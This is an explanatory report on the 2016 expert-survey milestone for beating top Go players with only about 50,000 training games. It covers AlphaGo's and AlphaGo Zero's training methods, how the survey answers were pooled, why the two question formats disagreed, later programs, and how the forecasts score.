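# The Go milestone in the 2016 survey of AI researchers

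## What the researchers were asked, and why the question limited training games

In May and June 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed machine learning researchers about progress in AI. For one question, the Go milestone, respondents estimated when an AI system would be able to defeat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played. The published median was 17.6 years.

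Without the limit on training games, the question would have been about when AI would win at Go, which it had already done. On 15 March 2016, seven weeks before the survey opened, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo finished a five-game match in Seoul, beating the South Korean professional Lee Sedol four games to one. In *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), called Lee the best player of the last decade. Lee, who won the fourth game, thought humans could still challenge the program, as DW's *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* (2016) reported. The survey team wanted to know how long it would take AI to beat a top professional with a human amount of practice.

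### How AlphaGo learned

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 board and compete for territory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives figures of about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game. For chess the figures are about 35 and 80. The number of possible move sequences is therefore about 360 digits long for Go and about 124 digits long for chess. No computer can search them all, so a program needs a way to guess which moves deserve attention and a way to judge who is ahead in an unfinished game.

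AlphaGo got both from neural networks, which learn by adjusting a large set of numerical weights until their outputs fit the training data. DeepMind's team first trained a network to predict human experts' moves, using about 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions it had not seen before, the network was right 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result. The team then used self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. The network played earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training procedure shifted its weights towards the winning side's moves. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only on human moves.

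The team then trained a separate "value network" to predict the winner from a position, but there were too few human games to do this well. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share the same result, so the network memorised how particular games had ended. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on games it had not. Silver and colleagues fixed this by generating 30 million new positions, each from a different game of self-play, after which the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. A method like this needs a great many games, which a computer can easily produce.

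During a match, AlphaGo also used a tree search, which looked ahead by trying out continuations from the current position. At each step the search followed the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability that the imitation network gave the move and N is the number of times the search had already tried it. The bonus led the search to try promising moves it had neglected. At the end of each line, the program combined the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated finish to the game. After searching, AlphaGo played the move it had visited most. It beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 this way in October 2015. Silver and colleagues noted that people had thought such a result was at least a decade away.

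### The survey and its respondents

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team approached everyone who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, two of the leading venues for machine learning research. They contacted 1,634 authors and received 352 responses (21%) between 3 May and 28 June 2016. They offered payment, promised confidentiality and left the subject out of the invitation, so that replies would not come mainly from people with strong views about the future of AI.

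The 21% response rate could have biased the results, so the team compared respondents with a random sample of authors who had not replied. They judged the differences small. Respondents were somewhat more junior, averaging 8.6 years in the field against 11.1, and had fewer citations. That probably matters little, since neither seniority nor citations predicted answers to the survey's main question, about when machines would outperform humans at every task. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) also raise the concern that authors at these two conferences represent machine learning and not the whole of AI. But machine learning researchers seem the right people to ask about how efficiently programs learn.

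The Go item was one of 32 "milestones", most of them narrow tasks such as folding laundry, composing a Top 40 song or winning the World Series of Poker. Each respondent saw four, picked at random. Go drew 42 answers, close to the average of 44 that each milestone would have drawn if all 352 respondents had answered four. The forecast therefore comes from a few dozen randomly assigned people, some of whom may never have worked on game-playing programs or played Go. They were also working quickly, as the team estimated 12 minutes for the whole questionnaire. On the opening screen, preserved in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the team warned of substantial uncertainties and asked people for their current best guesses.

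The team asked about the milestones in two ways, and each respondent saw only one. Those given the fixed-probabilities question estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Those given the fixed-years question estimated how likely the event was within 10, 20 and 50 years.

### The wording

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) includes the full text of the item. The task is to defeat the best Go players while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". Respondents read that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games of self-play, while Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 games in his life. The item gives no numerical limit, so the figure for Lee has to serve as one.

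The survey also defined a task as "feasible" if one of the labs with the most resources "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to. This definition makes the forecast harder to check. A program that beat the best players within the game limit would show that the task was feasible, but the lack of one would be much weaker evidence that it wasn't, because a lab might be able to build the program but have no interest in doing so.

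The question limits the number of training games but not computing power, so a lab could train a network of any size on the same 50,000 games repeatedly. It also does not limit tree search, because the continuations a program tries while choosing a move do not change its weights and are not training in the ordinary sense. Nor does the question specify how often the program must win. For the computer game StarCraft 2, the team specified at least half the time, but for Go they wrote only "defeat". Most people presumably had in mind a clear match win like AlphaGo's over Lee.

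### Where the figures came from

Both reference figures have a footnote citing *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016). The questionnaire dates the paper to 2015, but it appeared in April 2016, a few weeks after the Seoul match and a few weeks before the survey. Its four authors study the mind and brain as well as computation, and their passage on Go closely resembles the survey item. They call it a worthy goal to beat a top player "with the amount and kind of training human champions receive", then ask how a program might reach professional strength with only 50,000 games.

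Lake and colleagues count 160,000 games by human experts in AlphaGo's training, followed by 30 million games of self-play. Between the Nature paper and the Lee match, DeepMind retrained the program several times against increasingly strong versions of itself, which brought the total to at least 100 million games. Lake and colleagues got the 100 million figure from David Silver, the AlphaGo paper's lead author, in a personal communication. They give no source for their figure of 50,000 games for Lee, which they qualify with "probably". That would be about five and a half games a day for 25 years, which is believable only if it includes a lot of fast and informal play. If Lee actually played fewer games, the milestone would be harder to reach.

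Looking back ten years later, Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo had played "hundreds of thousands" of games against itself. That is hard to reconcile with the 30 million in the technical paper his company published at the time, which is the better evidence.

On the survey's figures the ratio is simple:

100,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 2,000

AlphaGo had played about two thousand games for every one of Lee's. A single training round used 30 million games, or 600 for every one of his. Even the human games AlphaGo learned from before any self-play came to a little over three times the game limit, and they had proved too few for the value network. A lab could not have met the milestone by using AlphaGo's method with less self-play. It would have needed a different way of learning, or a much better version of the old one.

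The figure of 2,000 overstates the gap somewhat because it compares total games, and AlphaGo finished stronger than Lee. A stricter comparison would count only the games AlphaGo needed to reach Lee's level, which must have been fewer.

### What the limit was meant to test

The ability in question is sample efficiency, which means needing little experience to reach a given level of skill. Lake and colleagues argue that people are far more sample-efficient than neural networks, and Go is a late example in their argument. They rely more on Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. The deep Q-network, a program that learned Atari games from the screen and the score, trained on Frostbite for the equivalent of 924 hours. It scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester who had trained for about two hours. Later variants reached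 83% and then 96% of the human score, but one of them reached only 3.5% after two hours of play, barely better than pressing buttons at random.

Two of the authors then tried the game themselves. Each watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube and beat the professional's average within 20 minutes of practice. This is thin evidence, since the test had only two subjects and both knew what they hoped to find, but a gap of hundreds of hours against minutes is large enough to show up without a careful experiment.

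Their explanation is that people start a game already understanding something about how objects move and what other agents want. They build a model of cause and effect and reuse what they learned from earlier tasks, rather than learning the game as a mass of patterns. A network like the deep Q-network starts each game with almost no knowledge.

A reviewer of the paper objected that the comparison is unfair, because the human has a lifetime of experience behind those two hours and the program has none. Lake and colleagues accept this difference and say it restates their own point, since people never start from scratch and a machine that is to learn like a person must also use prior knowledge. This is a reasonable answer for their purposes, because they want to know what such machines lack. But it also means that the ratio of 2,000 to 1 doesn't purely measure how well the two learners extract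 lessons from a game of Go. Lee's side of the ratio leaves out whatever he learned from teachers and from watching others play, both of which Lake and colleagues list among the ways people learn the game.

Lake and colleagues asked for the amount and kind of training that champions receive. The survey team kept only the amount, although the short label in their results table, "Go (same training as human)", suggests both. The team also limited the learner's experience in several neighbouring milestones, but was more explicit there about what else was allowed. A system that must recognise a new object from one labelled image "may train on labeled images of other objects". A system that must play an unfamiliar computer game after less than ten minutes of practice "may train on other games". The Go item has no such clause. A strict reader can take "training only on" to rule out everything except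 the permitted games of Go, while a more generous reader will let a program start, as Lee did, already knowing a good deal about the world.

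## What the researchers predicted

Grace and colleagues calculated the published median of 17.6 years by merging the answers to the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years versions of the question. The two groups of respondents disagreed widely about Go, so the median is not a typical answer to either version. The survey therefore contains three forecasts for Go, one from each group and one combined, and they give very different impressions of what the researchers expected.

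### The answers from each group

AI Impacts published each group's median answers separately. The dates in parentheses count from the middle of 2016. For people given the fixed-probabilities question, the medians were 3.5 years for a 10% chance (around the end of 2019), 8.5 years for a 50% chance (around the end of 2024) and 19.5 years for a 90% chance (around the end of 2035). For people given the fixed-years question, the medians were a 10% chance within 10 years (by mid-2026), 25% within 20 years (by mid-2036) and 60% within 50 years (by mid-2066).

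Both groups gave an answer for roughly the same date, about 20 years out, so the two can be compared directly. One group thought the milestone was 90% likely to be feasible by then, and the other thought it was 25% likely.

Grace and colleagues give the fixed years as 10, 25 and 50 in the appendix to their paper. The 25 is probably a mistake, because both the questionnaire that AI Impacts reproduced and the table of results have 20 instead.

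### How the paper gets 17.6 years

A respondent who gives three dates and probabilities has given three points on a curve that shows how the chance of the event grows with time. To combine people who answered different questions, the team needed the rest of each curve, because one group's answers were tied to set probabilities and the other's to set years. They filled in the curves with the gamma distribution, a standard way to describe how long something takes to happen. Its density at time t is

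f(t) = t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) · θ^k), for t > 0

Here k sets the shape of the curve, and θ, measured in years, stretches or compresses it. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. F(t), the chance that the event has happened by year t, is the area under the density from 0 to t. When k is a whole number, the gamma distribution describes the wait for the k-th of a series of random events that come θ years apart on average. With k = 1, the chance of the event in the coming year never changes. With a larger k, the event is unlikely at first and becomes more likely later, which is how most people think about hard research problems.

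The calculation then has three steps.

1. For each respondent, find the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the three points. "Closest" means least squares: for each point, take the gap between the stated probability and F(t), square it, and make the sum of the three squares as small as possible.
2. At every future year, average the probabilities from all the respondents' curves. The result is the pooled forecast.
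3. Find the year in which the pooled forecast reaches 50%.

The median forecast for Go was 17.6 years after the survey, around the turn of 2033–34. "Median" is slightly misleading because it suggests the middle respondent's answer. Katja Grace explained in a note on the paper that it refers to the 50% point of the averaged distribution.

### A worked example

Treating each group as one person who gave that group's median answers shows how the pooling works. This simplification is much cruder than the team's calculation, which used the individual answers.

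For the fixed-probabilities answers, the best fit is about k = 2.5 and θ = 4 years. This curve reaches 50% at 8.7 years. At the three dates the group named, it gives 12%, 49% and 92% instead of 10%, 50% and 90%. For the fixed-years answers, the best fit is about k = 1.47 and θ = 35 years. This curve is within a percentage point of all three answers and reaches 50% at about 40 years.

| Years after the survey | Fixed-probabilities curve | Fixed-years curve | Average |
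|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 4% | 13% |
| 10 | 58% | 10% | 34% |
| 15.3 | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| 20 | 92% | 24% | 58% |
| 50 | 100% | 60% | 80% |

The average of the two curves reaches 50% at about 15.3 years. Averaging their 50% dates would have given about 24 years, but the calculation averages their probabilities. By year 15 the fixed-probabilities curve is already above 80%, so the average reaches 50% while the fixed-years curve is still below 20%.

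One of these imaginary people thinks the milestone will very probably be feasible within 15.3 years and the other thinks it very probably won't, so neither puts the chance at 50%. The averaged curve also covers a wide range of dates, reaching 10% after about 4 years and 90% only after about 80.

The illustration's result is about two years earlier than the published figure. Some difference is expected because the medians don't show how much answers varied within each group. The groups may also have been unequal in size. The paper's table gives only the total of 42 respondents, and a split of 24 fixed-years to 18 fixed-probabilities respondents would move the crossing point in this example to between 17 and 18 years.

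### How much depends on the method

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 edition of the survey and criticised the gamma curve. The curve has only two parameters, so it generally cannot pass through three points, and fitting it changes respondents' probabilities even at the dates where their opinion is known. Least squares makes this worse near 0% and 100%, because it treats a gap of five percentage points as equally serious everywhere. For example, one respondent put the chance of an event at 90% within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor.

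When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through every point, though, the pooled forecasts hardly moved. The method of averaging mattered more. Taking the median of everyone's probabilities at each year, instead of the mean, makes the pooled forecast start lower and later climb higher. Adamczewski preferred the median but had very little confidence that it was an improvement. He did not test the Go milestone, where the effect would depend on the individual answers.

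A gamma curve also always approaches 100%. Someone who thinks the milestone may never be feasible can give a low chance even at 50 years in the fixed-years question, but the fitted curve will still turn that answer into a very late date. This affects the far end of the pooled forecast more than its 50% point.

These are fairly small problems next to the disagreement between the groups. No choice of curve will reconcile 90% with 25%.

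### Go among the other milestones

The table below compares Go with some other milestones. The middle columns give each group's median answer, and the last column gives the point at which the pooled forecast reaches 50%.

| Milestone | Years to a 50% chance (fixed-probabilities) | Chance within 10 years (fixed-years) | Pooled median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% | 3.6 |
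| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players | 5 | 70% | 6 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 5 | 40% | 6.6 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 10 | 50% | 8.8 |
| Match a novice at an unfamiliar game after 10 minutes' play | 10 | 25% | 12.4 |
| **Go milestone** | **8.5** | **10%** | **17.6** |
| Write a New York Times best-seller | 30 | 1% | 33 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 35 | 5% | 33.8 |
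| Do publishable mathematical research | 50 | 5% | 43.4 |

On the pooled figures, only three of the 32 milestones were further off than Go: writing a best-seller, matching the best entrants in the Putnam (a mathematics contest for university students) and proving new theorems fit for top journals. StarCraft 2, which no program had yet mastered, had a pooled median of 6 years. The median for Go was much longer because the milestone limited the number of training games.

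Some other milestones also tested sample efficiency, and respondents expected them sooner. But the two in the table require a program only to match or beat a novice, not the best players in the world.

The Go milestone's rank depends heavily on which group's answers are used. The fixed-probabilities group's medians placed it 13th soonest of the 32 milestones, ahead of mastering every Atari game. The fixed-years group gave it the fourth-lowest chance of being reached within ten years, just above the two mathematical tasks and the best-seller. The pooled ranking follows the fixed-years group. A reader who sees only the published table would conclude that machine learning researchers thought the milestone unusually hard, although about half of them apparently thought it ordinary.

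### Why the groups disagreed

The two questions should produce consistent answers. Someone who expects a 50% chance within 8.5 years should give a figure a little above 50% for 10 years. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the wording affected forecasts in their pilot studies and on every forecasting question in the survey, with the fixed-years version usually producing later forecasts. For the survey's main question, about machines outperforming humans at every task, the median date for a 50% chance was 40 years away, but people asked about the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%.

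Grace and colleagues do not say what causes the gap. One possibility is that the questions suggest different timescales. The fixed-years version includes 50 years, which may make a long wait seem reasonable, while the fixed-probabilities version has a blank that people can fill with small round numbers. Fifteen of the 32 medians for a 50% chance were exactly ten years, which looks like quick guessing. The fixed-probabilities version also requires a date by which respondents are 90% sure the milestone will be reached, which encourages them to assume that it will be. In the fixed-years version, their highest answer can be 60%.

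The wording probably doesn't fully explain the gap between the two groups' answers for Go, however. Fifteen milestones had a ten-year median, so if the wording had no effect, the fixed-years group should have given each of them a 50% chance within ten years. That group's median was below 50% for seven of them, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three. The wording therefore often made little difference at ten years, but for Go the answers were 10% and over 50%. A few other milestones had gaps about as large, such as beating novices at half of Atari games, which one group gave a 40% chance within ten years and the other 90%.

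Chance may account for part of this. If the 42 respondents divided evenly, each median for Go comes from about 21 people, and replacing two or three of them could have changed it noticeably. Opinions in the survey also varied widely for reasons unrelated to the wording. On the main question, the pooled forecast was 30 years for respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia and 74 years for those who had done so in North America. With groups this small, random assignment could easily have put more of the optimists on one side. The range around the Go date in the paper's timeline runs from the 25% to the 75% point of the pooled forecast. It reflects the respondents' uncertainty about the future and does not measure how much the result might have differed with another 42 people.

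Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in forecasting research on which wording produces better forecasts, so they averaged over both. There is some evidence in favour of fixing the years. Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, found that asking people for the probability at fixed values was slightly but consistently better than asking for the value at a fixed probability, including on accuracy. That gives a little more weight to the later Go forecast, but the advantage was small, and their participants worked through a series of comparisons, which is quite different from typing three numbers into a 12-minute survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, saw a similar gap on the main question in the 2023 edition, 34 years against 17, and still did not know which wording was more accurate.

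## Whether AlphaGo Zero or any later program met the milestone

As of December 2026, no published program appears to have met the Go milestone. The usual candidate is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2017. It was far stronger than any human player, but it trained on 4.9 million games, about 98 times as many as the milestone allows.

A program meets the milestone if it can beat the best human players after training on no more than about 50,000 games. Checking the training limit requires a rule for what counts as a game. If no program qualifies, the remaining question is whether a lab could have built one that did.

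### How AlphaGo Zero learned

The 2016 version of AlphaGo started by imitating human experts. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues left that stage out of AlphaGo Zero, which they describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They gave the program the rules and the symmetries of the board. Its network started with random weights, so it made random moves in its first games. This single network replaced AlphaGo's separate networks. For any position, it produced p, a probability for each move, and v, a prediction of the winner between −1 and +1.

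During self-play, the program ran a tree search of 1,600 simulations before each move. Because the search looked ahead, it usually preferred stronger moves than the network's first guess. The program stored the search's move probabilities, π, and at the end of the game the result, z, which was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network's weights, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

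l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network predicts the wrong winner. The second, a sum over all moves a, is large when the network's move probabilities differ from those of the search. The third keeps the weights small, which discourages memorising. As the network improved, the search became stronger and gave it better moves to learn from.

With this method, the program learns more from each game than AlphaGo did in its earlier self-play. The older procedure only shifted weights towards the winner's moves, whereas AlphaGo Zero had a recommendation from the search for every position. It still needed many games. It played roughly 196 batches of 25,000 games and would have reached the game limit after the second. At a steady rate of play, that would have taken about 45 minutes of the three-day run. After three hours, according to Silver and colleagues,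 the program was still greedily capturing stones, much like a human beginner.

### Strength and number of games

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol in Seoul. After 72 hours, the team played it against AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the Seoul match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. The team then trained a second version, with a larger network, for about 40 days and 29 million games. It won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. Some press reports confused the two matches. Smithsonian magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, for example, gave the score against Master as 100–0.

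These matches were all between programs, so AlphaGo Zero's superiority over people has to be inferred, but the inference is safe, and the program passes the test of strength. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, considered AlphaGo's three-game win in May 2017 over Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. Three games were too few to show that the program was better overall. But AlphaGo Zero, the October version, beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, so it would have been the favourite against Ke Jie even if the May version could beat him only slightly more than 11% of the time.

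It fails on the number of games:

4,900,000 ÷ 50,000 = 98

29,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 580

The three-day version of AlphaGo Zero used about 20 times fewer games than AlphaGo's 100 million. Reaching 50,000 games would require 2,000 times fewer.

Even that comparison overstates the reduction, because the 100 million games cover several rounds of retraining, while the 4.9 million come from a single run and leave out a preliminary run that DeepMind used to tune the search. The reduction is only sixfold compared with the 30 million games in one round of AlphaGo's training. But the milestone requires a program to beat the best humans, and AlphaGo Zero went well beyond that. If it played at a steady rate, it overtook AlphaGo Lee after about 2.45 million games. This is probably the fairest figure, and it is still 49 times the limit.

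### The case for counting AlphaGo Zero

The milestone limits the total number of games a program can use, and self-play games count toward that limit just as human games do. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, which was a major advance but is not enough to meet the milestone. Someone who remembers the milestone as a question about learning without human help might think it is.

Starting from scratch makes the 50,000-game limit harder to meet. For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games. This network was stronger at first, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it only at some point in the first 24 hours, by the end of which AlphaGo Zero would have played about 1.6 million games. A lab limited to 50,000 games would probably want many of them to be good human games.

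The better argument is that the number of games was falling quickly. It dropped about twentyfold in the 19 months between the Lee match and the *Nature* paper. A DeepMind experiment also suggested that programs could learn much more from the same games. The team trained four networks of different designs on one fixed set of self-play games. A newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Combining the move and value networks added about 600 more, partly because the combined network ran faster.

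If the twentyfold drop had continued at the same pace, the total would have fallen to around 730,000 games after one more year, still about 15 times the limit, and would have reached 50,000 in early 2020. Even on this optimistic assumption, the milestone was not feasible in October 2017, because the survey's definition allows a lab less than a year. The trend also rests on only two data points, and later programs did not continue it.

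### What counts as a game

Some descriptions of tree search make the number of games look much larger. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, call each search a series of "simulated games of self-play". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes AlphaGo Zero as playing 1,600 simulated games before each move. If these simulated games counted, a program making 75 moves in a match would play 120,000 games in that match alone, and no program that searched this way could meet the milestone.

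The survey team can't have meant to count simulations as games, since their figure of 100 million for AlphaGo counts whole games. Most of AlphaGo Zero's simulations also stopped at a new position, which the network evaluated, rather than continuing to the end of the game. They resemble the variations a professional thinks through at the board, which nobody would add to Lee's 50,000 games.

AlphaGo Zero's network learns from the results of its searches during training, however, so a lab could get around the limit by playing only 50,000 games and running a very large search on each position. That seems to be within the rules. But if the simulations ran to the end of the game and the network trained on those results, they would effectively be extra games of self-play. A sensible rule is to count every complete game whose moves or result affect the program's weights.

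Test games are a borderline case under this rule. After every 1,000 training steps, DeepMind tested the new version of the network in 400 games against the current best version. The new version took over generating the self-play games only if it won more than 55% of the test games. Over 700,000 training steps, the network played about 280,000 test games, more than five times the limit. It did not train on them directly, but their results determined which version produced the next training games. Lee's total presumably includes his tournament games, so there is a reasonable case for counting the test games too.

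Games that are studied rather than played count toward a program's total but not toward Lee's. A generous judge could raise the limit to make up for this. Someone who studied ten games a day for 25 years would get through about 91,000, which would bring the limit to roughly 141,000, but AlphaGo Zero used about 35 times that many.

Pretraining on other data could make more difference, since a model that had read books about Go might need far fewer games. The wording does not settle whether pretraining is allowed, but allowing it seems closer to the question's purpose, as long as any game records in the pretraining data count towards the limit.

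A lab could also satisfy the milestone's wording by training a new network on 50,000 games played by an existing superhuman program. But the millions of games that program trained on should count too, because the new network would depend on them and the result would be weak evidence of sample efficiency. One could argue against counting them because Lee also had teachers, and nobody adds their games to his.

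### Later programs

The table gives the number of training games for AlphaGo and the later programs with published totals.

| Program | Training games | Multiple of the game limit |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | 100 million | 2,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, three days (2017) | 4.9 million | 98 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days (2017) | 29 million | 580 |
| ELF OpenGo (2019) | 20 million | 400 |
| KataGo (2019) | 4.2 million | 84 |

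DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used a more general version of the method to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It surpassed AlphaGo Lee at Go after eight hours of training, whereas AlphaGo Zero took 36. But training time is a poor guide to sample efficiency, because AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), AlphaZero played about 20 million games of chess to reach superhuman play and 44 million over the whole run.

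Facebook's ELF OpenGo, an open-source version of AlphaZero, provides the most direct evidence of strength against human players. *ELF OpenGo* reports a 20–0 record against top professionals. KataGo then beat ELF's final model in three 400-game matches, winning 239, 246 and 254 games.

KataGo has the lowest total in the table, and some of its games were on smaller boards. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) explains how it learned faster. The network in a Go program is normally trained only on who won each game, which doesn't identify where on the board the game was lost. Wu also trained KataGo's network to predict the final score and the owner of each point, which gave it feedback on specific parts of the board. In a shorter run, training without these extra predictions took about 65% longer to reach the same strength.

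But Wu's main aim was to save computing power, and KataGo used about one-fiftieth as much as ELF. One of his techniques, searching deeply on only a quarter of moves and quickly on the rest, even let KataGo finish more games on the same hardware. Self-play games are easy to generate, so researchers have had little reason to limit them.

Wu's shorter runs reached roughly the level of a human professional in about two days. If KataGo had played its 4.2 million games at a steady rate over 19 days, it would have played about 440,000 in two days. The true number was probably higher, because the early networks were smaller and faster. So even professional strength, which isn't enough to beat the best players, seems to have taken at least nine times the game limit.

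More recent work has not come closer. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a program called QZero without search, reusing stored moves from its earlier games. They report performance comparable to AlphaGo's, but they compared QZero with AlphaGo's network playing without search. QZero reached amateur 5-dan on an online platform, which they estimate at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo, while top professionals are at about 3,600 to 3,800. They do not report how many games it played, but its memory held up to 150 million moves. Since a game had at most 722 moves, a full memory would contain more than 200,000 games. QZero is therefore too weak to meet the milestone and almost certainly used too many games.

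Learning quickly is much easier at a low level of play. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* describes a 2008 chess program that improved considerably after only 119 games, but the program's rating peaked at about 2,000, far below the ratings of the best players.

### Could a lab have done it?

The lack of a successful program does not settle whether the milestone is feasible. Katja Grace dealt with a similar problem in 2020 with another of the survey's milestones, which was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without game-specific knowledge. DeepMind had announced Agent57, which beat a human baseline on all 57 games in a standard Atari test.

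Grace found that professional testers had set the human baseline for at least 49 of the games, and that the program seemed to use no game-specific knowledge. The "all Atari games" condition was harder to assess because there are hundreds of them. But researchers had picked 50 of the 57 test games at random from a list of 123 suitable ones, so there was little reason to think the test was unusually easy. Grace judged that a well-resourced lab could probably handle the remaining Atari 2600 games within a year, and that the milestone was more likely than not feasible.

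A milestone can count as feasible before anyone has done the exact task, if the remaining step is small and there is good evidence that existing methods can take it. For Atari, the remaining step was more games of the same kind. For Go, a lab would have to train a program on 1/84 as many games as KataGo used, and sample efficiency is what the milestone tests. Agent57 is a good precedent for judging the question, but it does not support counting AlphaGo Zero.

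It is uncertain whether a leading lab could meet the milestone now. It could search more deeply and reuse the same games, but in an informal test by Wu, a run with deeper searches, and so fewer games, badly overfitted its data until he let it train on a larger stock of recent games. Published work has mostly tried to save computation, and nobody seems to have made a serious attempt to reach top strength on 50,000 games. No program has been shown to meet the milestone, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* also scores it as unmet.

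### The mistaken story about 2027

Months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, journalists were reporting that the survey's Go forecast had failed. Robotics Law Journal's *Oxford AI Predictions* (2017), apparently a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, said that experts had predicted in 2015 that AI would be better than humans at Go by about 2027. It said DeepMind had achieved this in two years instead of 12. InsideHook, crediting *Wired*, gave much the same account and said the win had happened the previous week, which must refer to the match against Ke Jie.

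Almost every part of this is wrong. The survey took place in 2016, and its respondents had published at the two conferences in 2015. The pooled forecast of 17.6 years points to the turn of 2033–34, and neither group's median for a 50% chance gives 2027. The source of that year is unclear, but Grace and colleagues give 2027 in their abstract for driving a truck, so someone may have confused the two milestones.

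The most serious change was leaving out the limit on training games, which made the question about something AlphaGo had already done. Readers at the time could have found the full, correct wording in Lubin's *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*, where it appeared alongside the 17.6-year median.

The story was believable partly because AlphaGo did win sooner than many experts expected, as Hassabis still points out. But those experts were predicting when a program would beat a champion, however much training it needed.

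## What the milestone shows about expert forecasts

The first date for checking the Go forecast passed in mid-2026, ten years after the survey. The fixed-years group had given a 10% chance that the milestone would be feasible by then, and the fixed-probabilities group had given more than 50%. No program had met the milestone, so the fixed-years group looks more accurate. But one result is weak evidence of how well these researchers forecast, and their answers on the other milestones are more informative.

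### Scoring the Go item

The Brier score is a simple measure of forecast accuracy. It is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The table takes its ten-year probabilities from the curves fitted to each group's medians in the earlier worked example.

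| Forecast | Chance by mid-2026 | Squared error if not feasible | Squared error if feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probabilities group | 58% | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Fixed-years group | 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Average of the two | 34% | 0.12 | 0.44 |

If the milestone wasn't feasible, the gap between 0.34 and 0.01 still isn't decisive. A 58% chance that it was feasible implies a 42% chance that it wasn't, while the fixed-years group's answer implied a 90% chance that it wasn't, so the result favours that group by only about two to one. This is also a single question, which a few dozen people answered quickly.

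The table's last column matters because nobody has shown that the milestone was out of reach. If a well-resourced lab could have met it within a year, the fixed-probabilities group did better. Anyone who puts the chance that a lab could have done so above 34%, halfway between the two forecasts, should expect that group to have the lower error. There is so little published work on the milestone that a reasonable person could choose a figure above or below 34%.

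The next date, roughly 2036, will be a stronger test. One group gave a 90% chance that the milestone would be feasible by then, and the other gave 25%. If it is still not feasible, their squared errors will be 0.81 and 0.06.

### How the whole set of forecasts did

In February 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities published *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, which covered all 32 milestones. The author used only the fixed-probabilities medians, because none of the dates in the fixed-years question had arrived. Since "feasible" allows a lab up to a year to do the work, the author compared what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023 with what respondents had expected to be feasible within 5.5 years of the survey.

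The author judged that labs had met 10 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, against about 9 expected. Go was among the 22 unmet. To calculate the Brier score, the author rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability respondents had been asked about, or up to 10% if it was lower than that. This gave 24 milestones a forecast of 10%, of which labs had met six. Seven had a forecast of 50%, and labs had met three. The only one at 90% was poker, which they had also met. The score is therefore

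(18 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) ÷ 32 = 0.21

The author then tested whether the researchers had been generally too optimistic or too pessimistic. Making every date 1.5 times further away worsened the score to 0.26, and making every date 1.5 times closer worsened it to 0.29. Even a factor of 1.2 worsened the score, to 0.25 for further dates and 0.24 for closer ones. The researchers seem to have judged the overall pace of progress about right.

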